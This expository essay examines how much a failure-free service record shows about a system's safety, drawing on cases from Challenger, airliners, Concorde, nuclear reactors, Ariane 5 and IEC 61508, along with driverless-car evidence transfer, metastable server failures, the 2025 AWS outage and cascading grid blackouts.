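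A log may record a failure but not what kind it was. Salako and Muhammad studied this problem using the example of a safety monitor in a driverless car. The monitor checks each manoeuvre the car is about to make and either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger.

In their analysis, the missing detail matters only once the monitor has failed, but then it can matter a great deal. In one scenario, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who takes the type of mistake into account then needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, about 1,000 times as many as an assessor who counts all failures alike.

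Under weaker assumptions, no amount of further safe operation can restore confidence after a false alarm. Suppose the assessor believes that even a good monitor sometimes fails, but cannot rule out that *all* its failures are missed dangers. In that least favourable case, a good monitor never raises a false alarm, so a single false alarm proves that this monitor is not good. An analyst who knew only that the monitor had failed once would miss this possibility and wrongly conclude that enough safe operation could restore confidence.

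Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor with an incomplete log consider every combination of failure types that fits the log, and use the lowest confidence that results. The assessor can also avoid the most extreme result by finding evidence that even the best monitors make both kinds of mistake at some minimum rate.

These calculations allow for missing details but not for wrong entries, which can be hard to avoid. When the monitor brakes and no accident follows, nobody sees what would have happened if it had not braked. The engineers have to reconstruct this with a simulation, and an error in the simulation can lead them to record a false alarm as a success, or a success as a false alarm.

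### Damaged seals on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Each such joint had two rubber rings, called O-rings, to keep the gas in.

The 24 Shuttle flights before the Challenger accident had all returned safely. By the rule of three, this record alone supported a 95% upper bound of about one disaster in eight flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA managers put the risk at about one in 100,000, while working engineers gave figures closer to one in 100. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' estimate from flights alone.

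The record of safe returns also left out damage to the boosters. NASA recovered them from the sea after almost every flight, and after the second, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring. They found similar damage after several later flights. Because the flights had succeeded, managers came to treat some erosion as acceptable.

Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so the erosion was "a clue that something was wrong". On one flight, the gas had eaten a third of the way into a ring. NASA described this as a safety factor of three, since tests suggested a ring would fail only if the erosion went three times as deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has no safety factor even though it is still standing, because engineers design a beam to carry its load without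 cracking.

The same flight can make an assessor more or less confident in the joint, depending on what the log records. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the joint has a dangerous fault, and that such a fault would destroy one flight in 100. If the log records only that the flight succeeded, the estimated chance of a fault falls to about 9.9%. Now suppose the log also records damage to a ring, which would happen on 25% of flights if the joint had the fault but on only 1% if it did not. The damage makes the odds of a fault about 25 times higher, so the estimated chance rises from 10% to about 74%. These percentages are invented, but the estimate would rise whenever a faulty joint was much more likely than a sound one to produce such damage.

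In NASA's defence, a near miss can also show that a protection works. On some flights, gas got past the first ring and the second ring held. That is evidence about the second ring under the conditions of those flights, but it cannot restore confidence in an analysis that predicted the first ring would hold. A single cause might also damage both rings, which would be a common-cause failure.

*Challenger* also launched outside the range of past experience, at about 36°F (2°C), some 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than any earlier launch. The commission found seal damage on every earlier launch below 61°F (16°C), compared with four of the 21 warmer ones. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching in the cold, but they could not prove that the seals would fail, and their managers overruled them.

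Near misses usually happen more often than accidents, so an operator can measure their rate much sooner. Turning that rate into an accident rate is harder, because it requires estimating how often a near miss would become an accident. Seven flights with damaged rings and no loss, for example, would still be compatible with a one-in-three chance that such damage destroys the Shuttle. NASA could have reduced that uncertainty by testing the joints in the cold or redesigning them, as it did after the accident. More launches without a loss would have reduced it only slowly, and each would have put a crew at risk.

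## When a service record carries over to a new design or a new use

A service record applies directly only to the system that produced it, under the conditions that system met. But regulators have to approve new aircraft before those aircraft carry passengers, and companies want to reuse old software or enter new markets without starting a new record. How much of the old record carries over depends on how similar the old and new cases are in the ways that affect safety.

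### Why jetliners are so reliable

Airliners seem to be about as reliable as they were certified to be, although no test could have shown this in advance. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer infers from accident rates that their critical systems average more than a billion hours between failures. He thinks analysis and testing are vital but stop being enough long before that level, because each tenfold improvement requires engineers to understand conditions ten times rarer. Manufacturers learned the rest from experience. Airliners flew an enormous number of hours, investigators carefully studied the failures and close calls, and manufacturers changed their designs slowly.

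Long operation does little to make a design safer unless the fleet flies enough to reveal hidden faults and engineers then correct them. Suppose a new airliner has 20 hidden faults, each of which causes one crash in 10 million flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies more than three million hours a year, so it would encounter each fault about once every three years. A fleet of 14 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would encounter each fault about once every 700 years. Even in the large fleet, the same fault will cause another crash unless someone investigates the first and corrects the design.

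Suppose engineers have removed 15 of a model's 20 faults when the manufacturer starts work on the next model. If that model keeps most of the old design and adds two new faults, it starts with seven. A completely new design might start with 20 different faults, and many of the lessons from the old model would be about parts it does not have. This is the argument for design stability, which means keeping successive designs similar enough that the service record of the old ones is still evidence about the new ones.

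Spinardi and Slayton (2015), in *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*, write that long-range airliners have changed only incrementally in fifty years, keeping a tubular fuselage, swept wings and a mostly aluminium structure. According to *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*, the designers of the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 learned from the crashes of another company's airliner, the British Comet, and added fail-safe features.

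The Boeing 737's loss rate fell over its first three generations, as Downer would expect. AirlineRatings' *How safe is the Boeing 737?* gives the rates as 1.8, 0.76 and 0.18 aircraft lost per million flights. This is weak support for his theory because pilot training and air traffic control improved over the same decades, and the figures include accidents in which nothing was wrong with the aircraft. The fourth generation, the 737 MAX, had a rate of 7.21 after its two early crashes. Much of the aircraft was familiar, but the software that caused the crashes was new to the 737, so the record of earlier models was no evidence about it.

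Regulators cannot easily enforce design stability. They can require more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification", but Downer points out that nobody can define a light modification perfectly. Much depends, then, on whether managers will turn down a lighter material or a cheaper method when they cannot prove that it is dangerous. Downer fears that Boeing has become less willing to do so. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because the bolts that should have held it were missing. Downer warns against drawing large conclusions from a small sample, but the case shows that the value of a service record also depends on how well aircraft are built and inspected. If that standard falls, the record becomes weaker evidence that later aircraft are safe, even if the design stays the same.

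A new design can turn out well. Downer's book *Rational Accidents* returns to design stability in a chapter on composite materials and Concorde. Boeing made much of the 787's structure from carbon-fibre composite, and that structure caused no fatal crash in the aircraft's first decade. The 787's lithium-ion batteries did much worse. Boeing had predicted that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two did so in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. Manufacturers had used composites in tails and other parts for decades, while large lithium-ion batteries were new to airliners. The difference fits Downer's theory about design stability, though two examples cannot establish it.

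### Concorde

Concorde was unusual and its fleet was small, so it had no stable earlier design to build on and flew relatively little. It entered commercial service in 1976 and had no fatal accident for 24 years. According to *Aircraft Safety Statistics*, a press article from 2000, many people considered its record the best of any airliner.

On 25 July 2000, an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of metal while taking off from Paris. A tyre burst, debris struck the wing, and leaking fuel caught fire. The crash killed all 109 people on board and four on the ground. It raised Concorde's loss rate from zero to 11.64 aircraft per million flights, which implies about 86,000 flights in total. A former head of accident investigation at Boeing put the total below 80,000, which would make the rate more than 12.5. Either figure is at least six times the rate for the oldest 737s and more than 60 times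 the rate for the third generation.

Concorde's 24 years without a crash were also weak evidence of safety, because the fleet had made only 86,000 flights. By the rule of three, that record gives a 95% upper bound of about 35 crashes per million flights. Each Concorde flew fewer than 1,000 hours a year, so the many years of service that people admired included relatively little flying. The 737 fleet had made more than 80 million flights by then, about a thousand times as many.

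One crash also gives only a rough estimate of the crash rate. With one crash in 86,000 flights, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 65 crashes per million flights. An aircraft as safe as the oldest 737s would have had about a 14% chance of at least one crash in that many flights, so bad luck could explain the difference between those 737s and Concorde. For an aircraft as safe as the third-generation 737, the chance would have been only about 1.5%. Concorde was therefore probably less safe than the best ordinary jets, but one crash is too little evidence to show by how much.

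There had been warnings before the crash. Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the nuclear reactor* reports that tyres had burst during take-off four times between 1979 and 1981. After the crash, engineers lined the fuel tanks and fitted stronger tyres, but the airlines retired Concorde in 2003. With a larger fleet, engineers would probably have learned sooner that these changes were needed, and many more flights would have benefited from them.

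### Nuclear reactors

Reactors have even less of the operating experience that made airliners reliable. A billion hours of operation is about 114,000 reactor-years, but the world's power reactors had run for a total of only about 14,500 by the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011. That experience covers many designs, and even reactors of the same type often differ from site to site. The industry also cannot learn from dozens of meltdowns the way aviation learned from crashes.

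The record is still long enough to test some predictions. The first large US risk study, in 1975, estimated that a reactor would suffer a core meltdown about once in 20,000 years. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency later set targets for severe core damage of at most once in 10,000 years for existing plants and once in 100,000 for new ones. By 2011 there had been three well-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The table shows how likely three or more would have been at each rate, if accidents occurred independently.

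| Assumed rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 14,500 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.45 | about 18% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.73 | about 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | about 0.05% |

The record fits the target for existing plants, fits the 1975 estimate poorly, and rules out an average rate of one in 100,000 for the reactors that have run. It cannot test the rates that makers calculate for the newest designs, some of which are below one in a million, because those reactors have hardly begun to operate.

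The observed rate depends on what counts as an accident. Three accidents in 14,500 reactor-years is about one per 4,800 reactor-years. Fuel melted in three reactors at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five, or about one per 2,900. Some fuel also melted at Fermi in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, and including these would raise the rate further.

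In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016), Suvrat Raju used Bayesian methods to compare the industry's predictions with the record, and rejected the predictions with very high confidence. In *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (2014), Escobar Rangel and Lévêque objected to treating every reactor-year as an independent trial with the same risk. Their model gave recent years more weight, and Fukushima multiplied its estimate of the risk of a meltdown in the following year by ten, which was possible only because the record contains so little data.

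Critics of such studies object to pooling different designs. Chernobyl's reactor could become more reactive as its cooling water boiled away, and it had no full containment building. Engineers who build ordinary water-cooled reactors therefore see little reason to include its accident when estimating the risk of their own. They can also say that operators reformed their training after Three Mile Island, and that Fukushima's owner had badly underestimated how high a tsunami could be.

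Each point is reasonable, but an analyst who makes such exclusions after every accident will always find a clean record. The exclusions also leave less operating experience to draw on. If reactors of one design have run for a total of 500 years without a meltdown, the 95% upper bound on their meltdown rate is one in 167 years, which is far too high to confirm a predicted rate of one in 100,000 years. Raju found that his main conclusion held under any reasonable variation in safety between periods and regions, but that the data could not show whether one design was safer than another. Pooled data can therefore discredit a very low average accident rate, but a regulator cannot use them to determine how safe the next reactor will be.

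Breakthrough Institute's *Wide-Body Aircraft* is more hopeful about the comparison, finding "a striking resemblance" between the two industries in market structure and technological complexity. But a similar market does not give reactors a similar service record. Building many copies of one reactor would help, as France's standardised plants show, but the copies can share a defect. In late 2021, the French operator EDF found corrosion cracks in the pipes of one reactor, and then had to shut about a dozen to check for the same problem.

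### Ariane 5

Unchanged software can fail in a new use, as it did in the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused guidance software from Ariane 4. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence.

The inquiry board traced the failure to software that converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold nothing above 32,767. The value had never exceeded that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The conversion failed and the guidance unit shut itself down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read an error message from the guidance unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

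The engineers had considered this kind of error. They had protected four of the seven values that might overflow and left three unprotected, partly to save computing time, because they judged that those three could not grow too large. This was correct for Ariane 4. The calculation that failed had no purpose after Ariane 5 left the ground. Ariane 4 had needed it to keep running for a short time in case someone wanted to restart an interrupted countdown quickly.

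No number of successful Ariane 4 flights would have revealed the problem, because none would have reached a speed high enough to cause the failure. The board found that nobody had tested the guidance unit with Ariane 5's planned trajectory, and that such a test would have exposed the fault.

### The "proven in use" rule

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a way to take credit for past use. An engineer may argue that a component is "proven in use" if it has run for long enough without failing. The calculation is the rule of three, except that the usual 99% confidence requires 4.6 instead of 3. To support a rate no worse than one failure per 100,000 hours, the record must therefore contain

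4.6 × 100,000 = 460,000

failure-free hours. This is the "nearly 500,000" hours in *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on evaluating critical software. One copy would need about 52 years to collect them, while 1,000 copies would need less than three weeks. The result is a limit on the rate, so it does not promise 100,000 hours without a failure. A system exactly at the limit would have only a 37% chance of running that long.

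For a system that works continuously, the least demanding level in the standard allows at most one failure per 100,000 hours. The strictest level allows at most one per 100 million hours, and it takes 460 million hours of operation without a failure to support a claim that a system meets it.

Some companies have records this long and want to "put in the numbers", as Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe it. They argue that this generally will not work, because the calculation is valid only under strict conditions:

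- The inputs in the new use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the old.
- The software's output must depend only on its current input, or on a defined sequence of inputs since it last started afresh.
- The software must start each time from a known state, or the engineer must identify and leave out the exceptions.
- The chance of failure must stay constant over time.
- Someone must have detected every failure, including any that another failure hid.
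- Nothing in the surroundings that the log does not mention may affect the software.

The book chapter adds that the software must have been identical throughout, with no updates.

Ladkin and Littlewood use a maintenance mode to show why "very similar" inputs are not enough. Some critical software has a mode that lets technicians inspect its internal data, and a particular combination of inputs switches it on. The software does not do its normal job in this mode. The old log will probably contain no such episodes, because nobody counts maintenance as normal use. If the new application occasionally produces that combination by accident, the software will fail, even though its inputs otherwise match the old ones.

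In their example of a hidden influence from the surroundings, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. If the program had only been used where the signals were good, no one could have detected this dependence from a clean log.

The conditions are especially hard to meet for an operating system, even if a company has a log of 100 million failure-free hours, more than twice what the standard's second-strictest level requires. An operating system's state depends on much of what has happened since it started, so for statistical purposes a single input is everything it received between start-up and shutdown, including the timing. Such a sequence will almost never occur twice, and Ladkin and Littlewood do not see how anyone could show that future sequences will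 follow the same distribution as those in the log.

The rule suits a reactor's protection system much better. Such a system typically responds to a short series of measurements and then returns to its starting state. It may need some memory, for example to calculate how fast a temperature is rising, but engineers can treat the whole series as one input.

### Partial credit after a change

The book chapter rejects relaxing the rule slightly and accepting slightly less confidence when a record fails one of these conditions, because software can behave very differently after a tiny change in its inputs. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think discarding the record altogether is too severe. They agree that a small change can greatly reduce reliability, but say that this is rare, so the old record still has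 some value.

The two positions can be reconciled. The standard calculation does not cover a changed system, but a different calculation can, if the assessor states how likely it is that the change made the system less safe. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give an example based on conservative Bayesian inference. A driverless car has operated safely in a city during autumn and winter, and will now operate there unchanged in spring and summer. The record counts scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events, and the assessor wants confidence that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 scenarios.

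Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider an assessor who is 80% confident that a car meets a design goal of at most one failure in 10,000 scenarios in winter, and equally confident that it does so in summer. The assessor is also 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, partly because dangerous scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The researchers calculate that 1,000 scenarios completed safely in winter can then replace about 120 in summer.

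Experience in the old use counts for little in the new one because of the cases that the assessor's beliefs do not exclude. The table shows one unfavourable prior consistent with all those beliefs, and how likely each possibility under that prior was to produce a record of 1,000 safe winter scenarios and 200 safe summer ones.

| Possibility | Prior probability | Chance of producing the record | Product |
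|---|---|---|---|
| The car just meets the goal in both seasons | 70% | 0.887 | 0.621 |
| It never fails in winter, but fails just over once in 1,000 scenarios in summer | 10% | 0.819 | 0.082 |
| It fails just over once in 1,000 scenarios in both seasons | 10% | 0.301 | 0.030 |
| It always fails in winter, but just meets the goal in summer | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The car is good enough for summer in the first and last rows. The assessor's confidence is therefore

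0.621 / (0.621 + 0.082 + 0.030) ≈ 0.85.

Without the winter record, the worst-case confidence after 200 safe summer scenarios would be about 83%, and reaching 85% would take about 160 more. This is close to the published exchange rate, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of about 90% for the same record. Their figure should be the lowest that the stated beliefs allow, but the prior in the table gives a lower one, so their exact numbers need checking.

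The second row limits the credit because a car that never fails in winter always produces a clean winter record, so no amount of winter driving can count against that possibility. A very long record even lowers confidence, to below 1% after 100,000 safe winter scenarios. A car that fails once in 10,000 would almost certainly have failed by then, so the first row becomes very unlikely while the second remains possible.

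Salako and colleagues found the same effect when a driverless car moves from one city to another. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets a design goal of one fatal event in 10 billion miles in each city, and 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for it than the first. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the car causes no more than one fatal event in 100 million miles in the second city, roughly the rate for human drivers. Without the first city's record, this takes about 75 million safe miles in the second city. With 460 million safe miles in the first city, their formula reduces the requirement to about 17 million, but with 10 billion it raises the requirement to about 112 million.

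They expect readers to object that nobody believes a car is likely to be bad in one city *because* it is extremely good in another. They agree, but point out that nothing the assessor said rules this out. An assessor with evidence that a car that does well in one city tends to do well in the other should state that belief too, so that the calculation can use it. An odd result like this is useful because it shows which belief the argument still needs.

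### Grounds for believing that a change did no harm

The method depends on the belief that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues describe several reasons to believe this and explain how each can fail.

| Ground | How the belief can still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The developers used better methods for the new system | It may be an unusually poor result of a good method, or the old system an unusually good result of a worse one |
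| Engineers removed known faults | Repairs sometimes introduce new faults |
| Engineers added an independent safety device | Added safety devices occasionally make a system less safe |
| The old conditions, or the tests, contained more of the difficult situations | Someone may have misjudged which situations are difficult for this system |
| The product has worked well elsewhere, and the new use has fewer demanding inputs | It may still prove less reliable in the new use, possibly much less |

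The argument from difficult situations works by simple averaging. Suppose the driverless car fails in one in 1,000 dangerous scenarios and one in 100,000 ordinary ones. Its overall failure probability in winter is

0.14 × 0.001 + 0.86 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00015,

and in summer

0.09 × 0.001 + 0.91 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0001.

The estimate that the car is a third safer in summer assumes that dangerous scenarios are equally hard for it in both seasons. If winter's dangers are mostly rain and summer's are mostly low sun and crowds of cyclists, the car might be twice as likely to fail in a summer one. Its overall failure probability in summer would then be about 0.00019, higher than in winter, even though summer has fewer dangerous scenarios. To justify believing that the car is safer in summer, the assessor therefore needs evidence of how it copes with each kind of danger, as well as weather and traffic statistics.

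The confidence figure should come from the history of similar changes. If none of 18 comparable repairs did harm, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini give for past projects supports 95% confidence that the next one will do no harm. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to try several versions of the belief and keep the one that gives the best result.

Small changes also add up. If each update to a system has a 98% chance of doing no harm, the chance that 35 independent updates all do no harm is only about 49%. An assessor who compares each version only with the one before may never notice how far the latest has moved from the version with the service record. US rules for medical devices allow this kind of chain, because a maker can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, which may have been cleared the same way. DePuy's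 metal-on-metal hip implant reached US patients through this route without a clinical trial. The company recalled it in 2010, after too many patients had needed a second operation.

### Ageing

A service record can stop being a good guide even when the design and location stay the same, because metal cracks and seals harden with age. A thousand aircraft that have each flown for ten years provide 10,000 aircraft-years of experience, but none with an aircraft in its eleventh year. The Aloha 737 was one of the most heavily used aircraft of its type, so the rest of the fleet provided little evidence of how so many flights would affect its fuselage.

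A service record should list exposure by age as well as in total. Operators need to inspect the few oldest or most heavily used copies most closely, because only those can reveal problems the others will develop later. Testers can also age one copy faster than the fleet, but the test must reproduce corrosion as well as the number of flights.

Whether software fails can depend on how long it has run since it last started. In 2015, the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after 248 days of continuous electrical operation. A counter in the software of the generator control units would overflow, and if the units had started together, they would all shut down together. Boeing found the fault in a laboratory test. Until new software was ready, airlines had to switch the power off and on at regular intervals. The fleet could have flown for many millions of hours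 without revealing the problem if no aircraft had stayed powered for 248 days at a time.

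## Why systems can fail suddenly above a certain load

A service record covers only the loads that a system has carried, such as the weight on a bridge, the power flowing through a grid or the number of requests that reach a computer each second. Many systems perform slightly worse with each increase in load. Others have a load threshold, a level above which their behaviour abruptly gets worse, and years of good service below the threshold may not show where it is.

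### What past loads show about a bridge

If a bridge carries a 40-tonne lorry without damage, we know it could carry at least 40 tonnes that day. The crossing isn't direct evidence that it could carry 41. To judge whether it can take heavier loads, engineers have to rely on theory, such as a calculation of the stress in the steel, or on the margin the designers added.

Engineers can also put a known weight, called a proof load, on the bridge to see whether it holds. The table uses invented figures to show how an engineer's beliefs might change after the bridge passes a 40-tonne test. The last column is for a bridge with many years of traffic but no proof test. The engineer knows that 30-tonne lorries have crossed it and thinks there is a 70% chance that a 40-tonne lorry has too.

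| Greatest load the bridge can carry | Belief at the start | After a 40-tonne proof load | After years of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 tonnes | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 to 40 tonnes | 15% | 0% | about 5% |
| 40 to 50 tonnes | 30% | 37.5% | about 36% |
| More than 50 tonnes | 50% | 62.5% | about 59% |

The test rules out every strength below 40 tonnes, so the probabilities of the remaining strengths rise in proportion. But the chance that the bridge would fail under 50 tonnes falls only from 50% to 37.5%, and another thousand crossings at 40 tonnes would not reduce it further. Past traffic is weaker evidence than the test because nobody knows exactly how heavy the heaviest lorry was.

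Testers can learn a little about higher loads if they add the weight in steps and measure how far the bridge bends. If the bending stays proportional to the weight, and the bridge springs back afterwards, the steel is behaving as the theory predicts. But a heavy test can damage the bridge, for example by starting a crack, and a bridge that passes may later rust.

### Swaying on the Millennium Bridge

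Weight is not always the load that matters, even on a bridge. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. With up to 2,000 people on it at once, the deck swayed sideways so much that some of them held on to the handrails, and the bridge closed two days later. It was easily strong enough for the crowd's weight, but the way people walked made it sway.

Each step on a footbridge pushes the deck slightly to one side. On a still deck, the pushes of many people largely cancel out. When the deck moves, people adjust their steps to keep their balance, and their pushes then tend to add to the movement. Friction in the structure removes some energy from each swing. With few walkers, friction removes more energy than they add, so the swaying dies away. Above a certain number, the walkers add more energy than friction removes, and even a barely noticeable sway keeps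 growing.

Arup, the engineering firm that designed the bridge, tested this by having more and more people walk along the northern span. The swaying stayed slight as the number rose past 150, then grew quickly at about 166 walkers. A test with 150 people would not have revealed the problem. Engineers had already described the same effect on a Japanese footbridge, but design codes did not cover it.

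Arup added about 90 dampers, which absorb the energy of the swaying and so raise the number of walkers needed to start it. About 2,000 people walked across in a final test in January 2002, and the bridge reopened the next month.

### Queues near full capacity

Computers that handle requests can also seem well within their limits until shortly before they are overloaded. Suppose a server can handle an average of 100 requests a second. Requests arrive at random, and some take longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the mean time from a request's arrival to its completion, in seconds, is

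1 / (capacity − demand).

| Requests per second | Mean time |
|---|---|
| 25 | 13 milliseconds |
| 50 | 20 milliseconds |
| 90 | 100 milliseconds |
| 99 | 1 second |

At 99 requests a second, the time is 30 times higher than the roughly 33 milliseconds that a straight line through the first two rows would predict. Close to full capacity, the server has almost no spare time to catch up after a chance burst of requests, so the queue stays long.

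If demand exceeds capacity, the queue keeps growing. When a server that can handle 100 requests a second receives 110, ten more join the queue every second, and after a minute 600 are waiting. But a simple queue recovers once demand falls. If demand drops to 60 requests a second, the server can clear 40 waiting requests every second, so it clears the 600 in 15 seconds.

### Retries that keep an overload going

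Many programs resend a request if no answer arrives within a set time. This usually improves the everyday service record. If one request in 100 fails by chance, a single retry reduces the failures to about one in 10,000 and adds only about 1% to the server's work.

Retries make it harder to recover from an overload. Suppose a server that can handle 100 requests a second normally receives 60, then stalls for ten seconds. By the time it resumes, so many requests are waiting that each new one times out before the server reaches it. If the senders retry every request once, demand becomes 120 a second. The server is working at full capacity again, but the queue grows by 20 requests every second. Many of the requests it completes are also useless because their senders have already given up. The outage therefore continues after the stall has ended.

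With fewer than 50 requests a second, the server would recover by itself. At 45, for example, retries would raise demand to 90, which is still below capacity, so the queue would shrink. Between 50 and 100 requests a second, the server can work perfectly for years until a disturbance is large enough to set off the retries.

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, call this kind of breakdown a metastable failure. A trigger causes an overload, and a feedback loop then keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. They compare such failures to "black swan events" because nothing in the past suggests that they could happen. Brooker (2021), an engineer who reviewed the paper on his blog, thought it overstated the novelty of the work, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of similar problems.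 Both views can be right, because a service's history may contain no warning even when general theory gives its engineers good reason to look for the problem.

The theory also gives a safe level of load. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, show that a system always recovers when the trigger has gone if its normal load is below

normal capacity / (largest increase in load × largest reduction in capacity),

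where the two factors describe what the feedback loop can do at worst. One retry can double the load, which gives the limit of 50 in the example. Four retries can multiply it by five, which lowers the limit to 20. If an overload also halves the server's capacity, the limit with one retry is 100 / (2 × 2), or 25. If there is no cap on retries, no load is completely safe.

Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If its operator adds a cache, which stores copies of popular answers, and the cache handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. Few operators would leave that extra capacity idle. But if the cache loses its contents while the service is running at that rate, the database suddenly receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. These requests time out before their answers can go into the cache, so the cache stays empty.

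### How often metastable failures happen

Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 likely metastable failures. They also studied one from the inside at Twitter, where some of them worked. Retries helped sustain more than half of the failures from public reports. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration or a hidden bug, and about 35% of the incidents involved a sudden increase in load. Most of the outages lasted between 1.5 and 73.5 hours. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, metastable failures caused at least four of 15 major outages in a decade.

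Like accident investigations, these reports show that the problem is real but do not give a failure rate. Many also lack detail, so Huang and colleagues had to use judgement, and marked several cases as only plausible.

Huang and colleagues also produced metastable failures deliberately. In one experiment, a program sent about 6,200 requests a second to a database that kept copies of its data on three computers. The program waited three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then briefly reduced the processing power of the main computer.

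| Reduction in processing power | Duration | Requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the second run, the program was soon sending about 20,000 requests a second, including retries, but only about 600 succeeded. The database still had not recovered when the run ended after 500 seconds. A load of 6,200 requests a second was safe during one disturbance but unsafe during another that lasted a second longer, so the threshold depends on the disturbance as well as the request rate. One run at each setting is not enough to locate the threshold exactly.

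### Amazon's outage in October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a major outage in the company's Northern Virginia data centres on 19 and 20 October 2025. The longest part of the outage began after engineers had repaired the original fault.

The trigger was a rare timing fault. AWS uses several copies of a program to update the network addresses of its services. One copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was deleting outdated sets at that moment, deleted the old set that had just come into use. At 11:48 p.m., DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend, no longer had an address. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m.

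By then, a second problem had built up in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its control system keeps a "lease" on each physical server, which it maintains by checking the server every few minutes. These checks need DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the control system tried to set up a very large number of leases at once. The work took so long that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

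The engineers had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other measures, they limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the control computers, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

The backlog then slowed the system that connects new virtual servers to the network. Automatic health checks tested new servers before their connections were ready, wrongly marked healthy equipment as faulty, and took it out of service. Engineers switched off part of this automatic protection at 9:36 a.m. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, although the original fault lasted little more than two and a half.

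Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, so an operator watching only those would have seen nothing wrong with EC2. The control system normally had only to maintain existing leases, and even a long record of doing so was little evidence that it could rebuild so many at once. AWS had tested its systems at large scale before, but it now plans extra tests of how the control system recovers.

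This is AWS's own account, and outsiders cannot check most of it. The unflattering parts are more believable, such as the company's admission that it had no recovery procedure.

### Failures that spread through a network

Overload can also spread from one part of a system to another. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. A switch in New York reset itself after a minor fault. When it came back, it sent messages to neighbouring switches in quick succession, and a software fault made some of them reset too. Their messages then made other switches reset. For about nine hours, AT&T failed to connect roughly half of its long-distance calls. Its engineers stopped the cycle by reducing the number of messages between switches.

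Electricity grids are the best-studied example. When a power line fails, the power it was carrying moves to other lines, which may then overload and disconnect. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, use a simple model to explain why the danger rises sharply. In this model, the lines differ only in their spare capacity, and each failure adds the same small load to every other line.

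Suppose there are 1,000 lines, with spare capacities spread evenly between zero and 200 megawatts, and each failure adds 0.1 megawatts to every other line. On average, 1,000 × 0.1 / 200, or 0.5, further lines will fail. Those failures cause others in turn, and while the cascade is small compared with the grid, the average total from one initial failure is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

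As demand grows, the lines have less spare capacity. When the largest spare capacity is about 111 megawatts, each failure causes an average of 0.9 others, and the total number of failures averages 10. At about 101 megawatts, each failure causes an average of 0.99 others, and the total averages about 100. The total follows a formula of the same form as the one for the queue. At 100 megawatts, each failure causes an average of one other, and below this critical point a single failure can spread through most of the grid.

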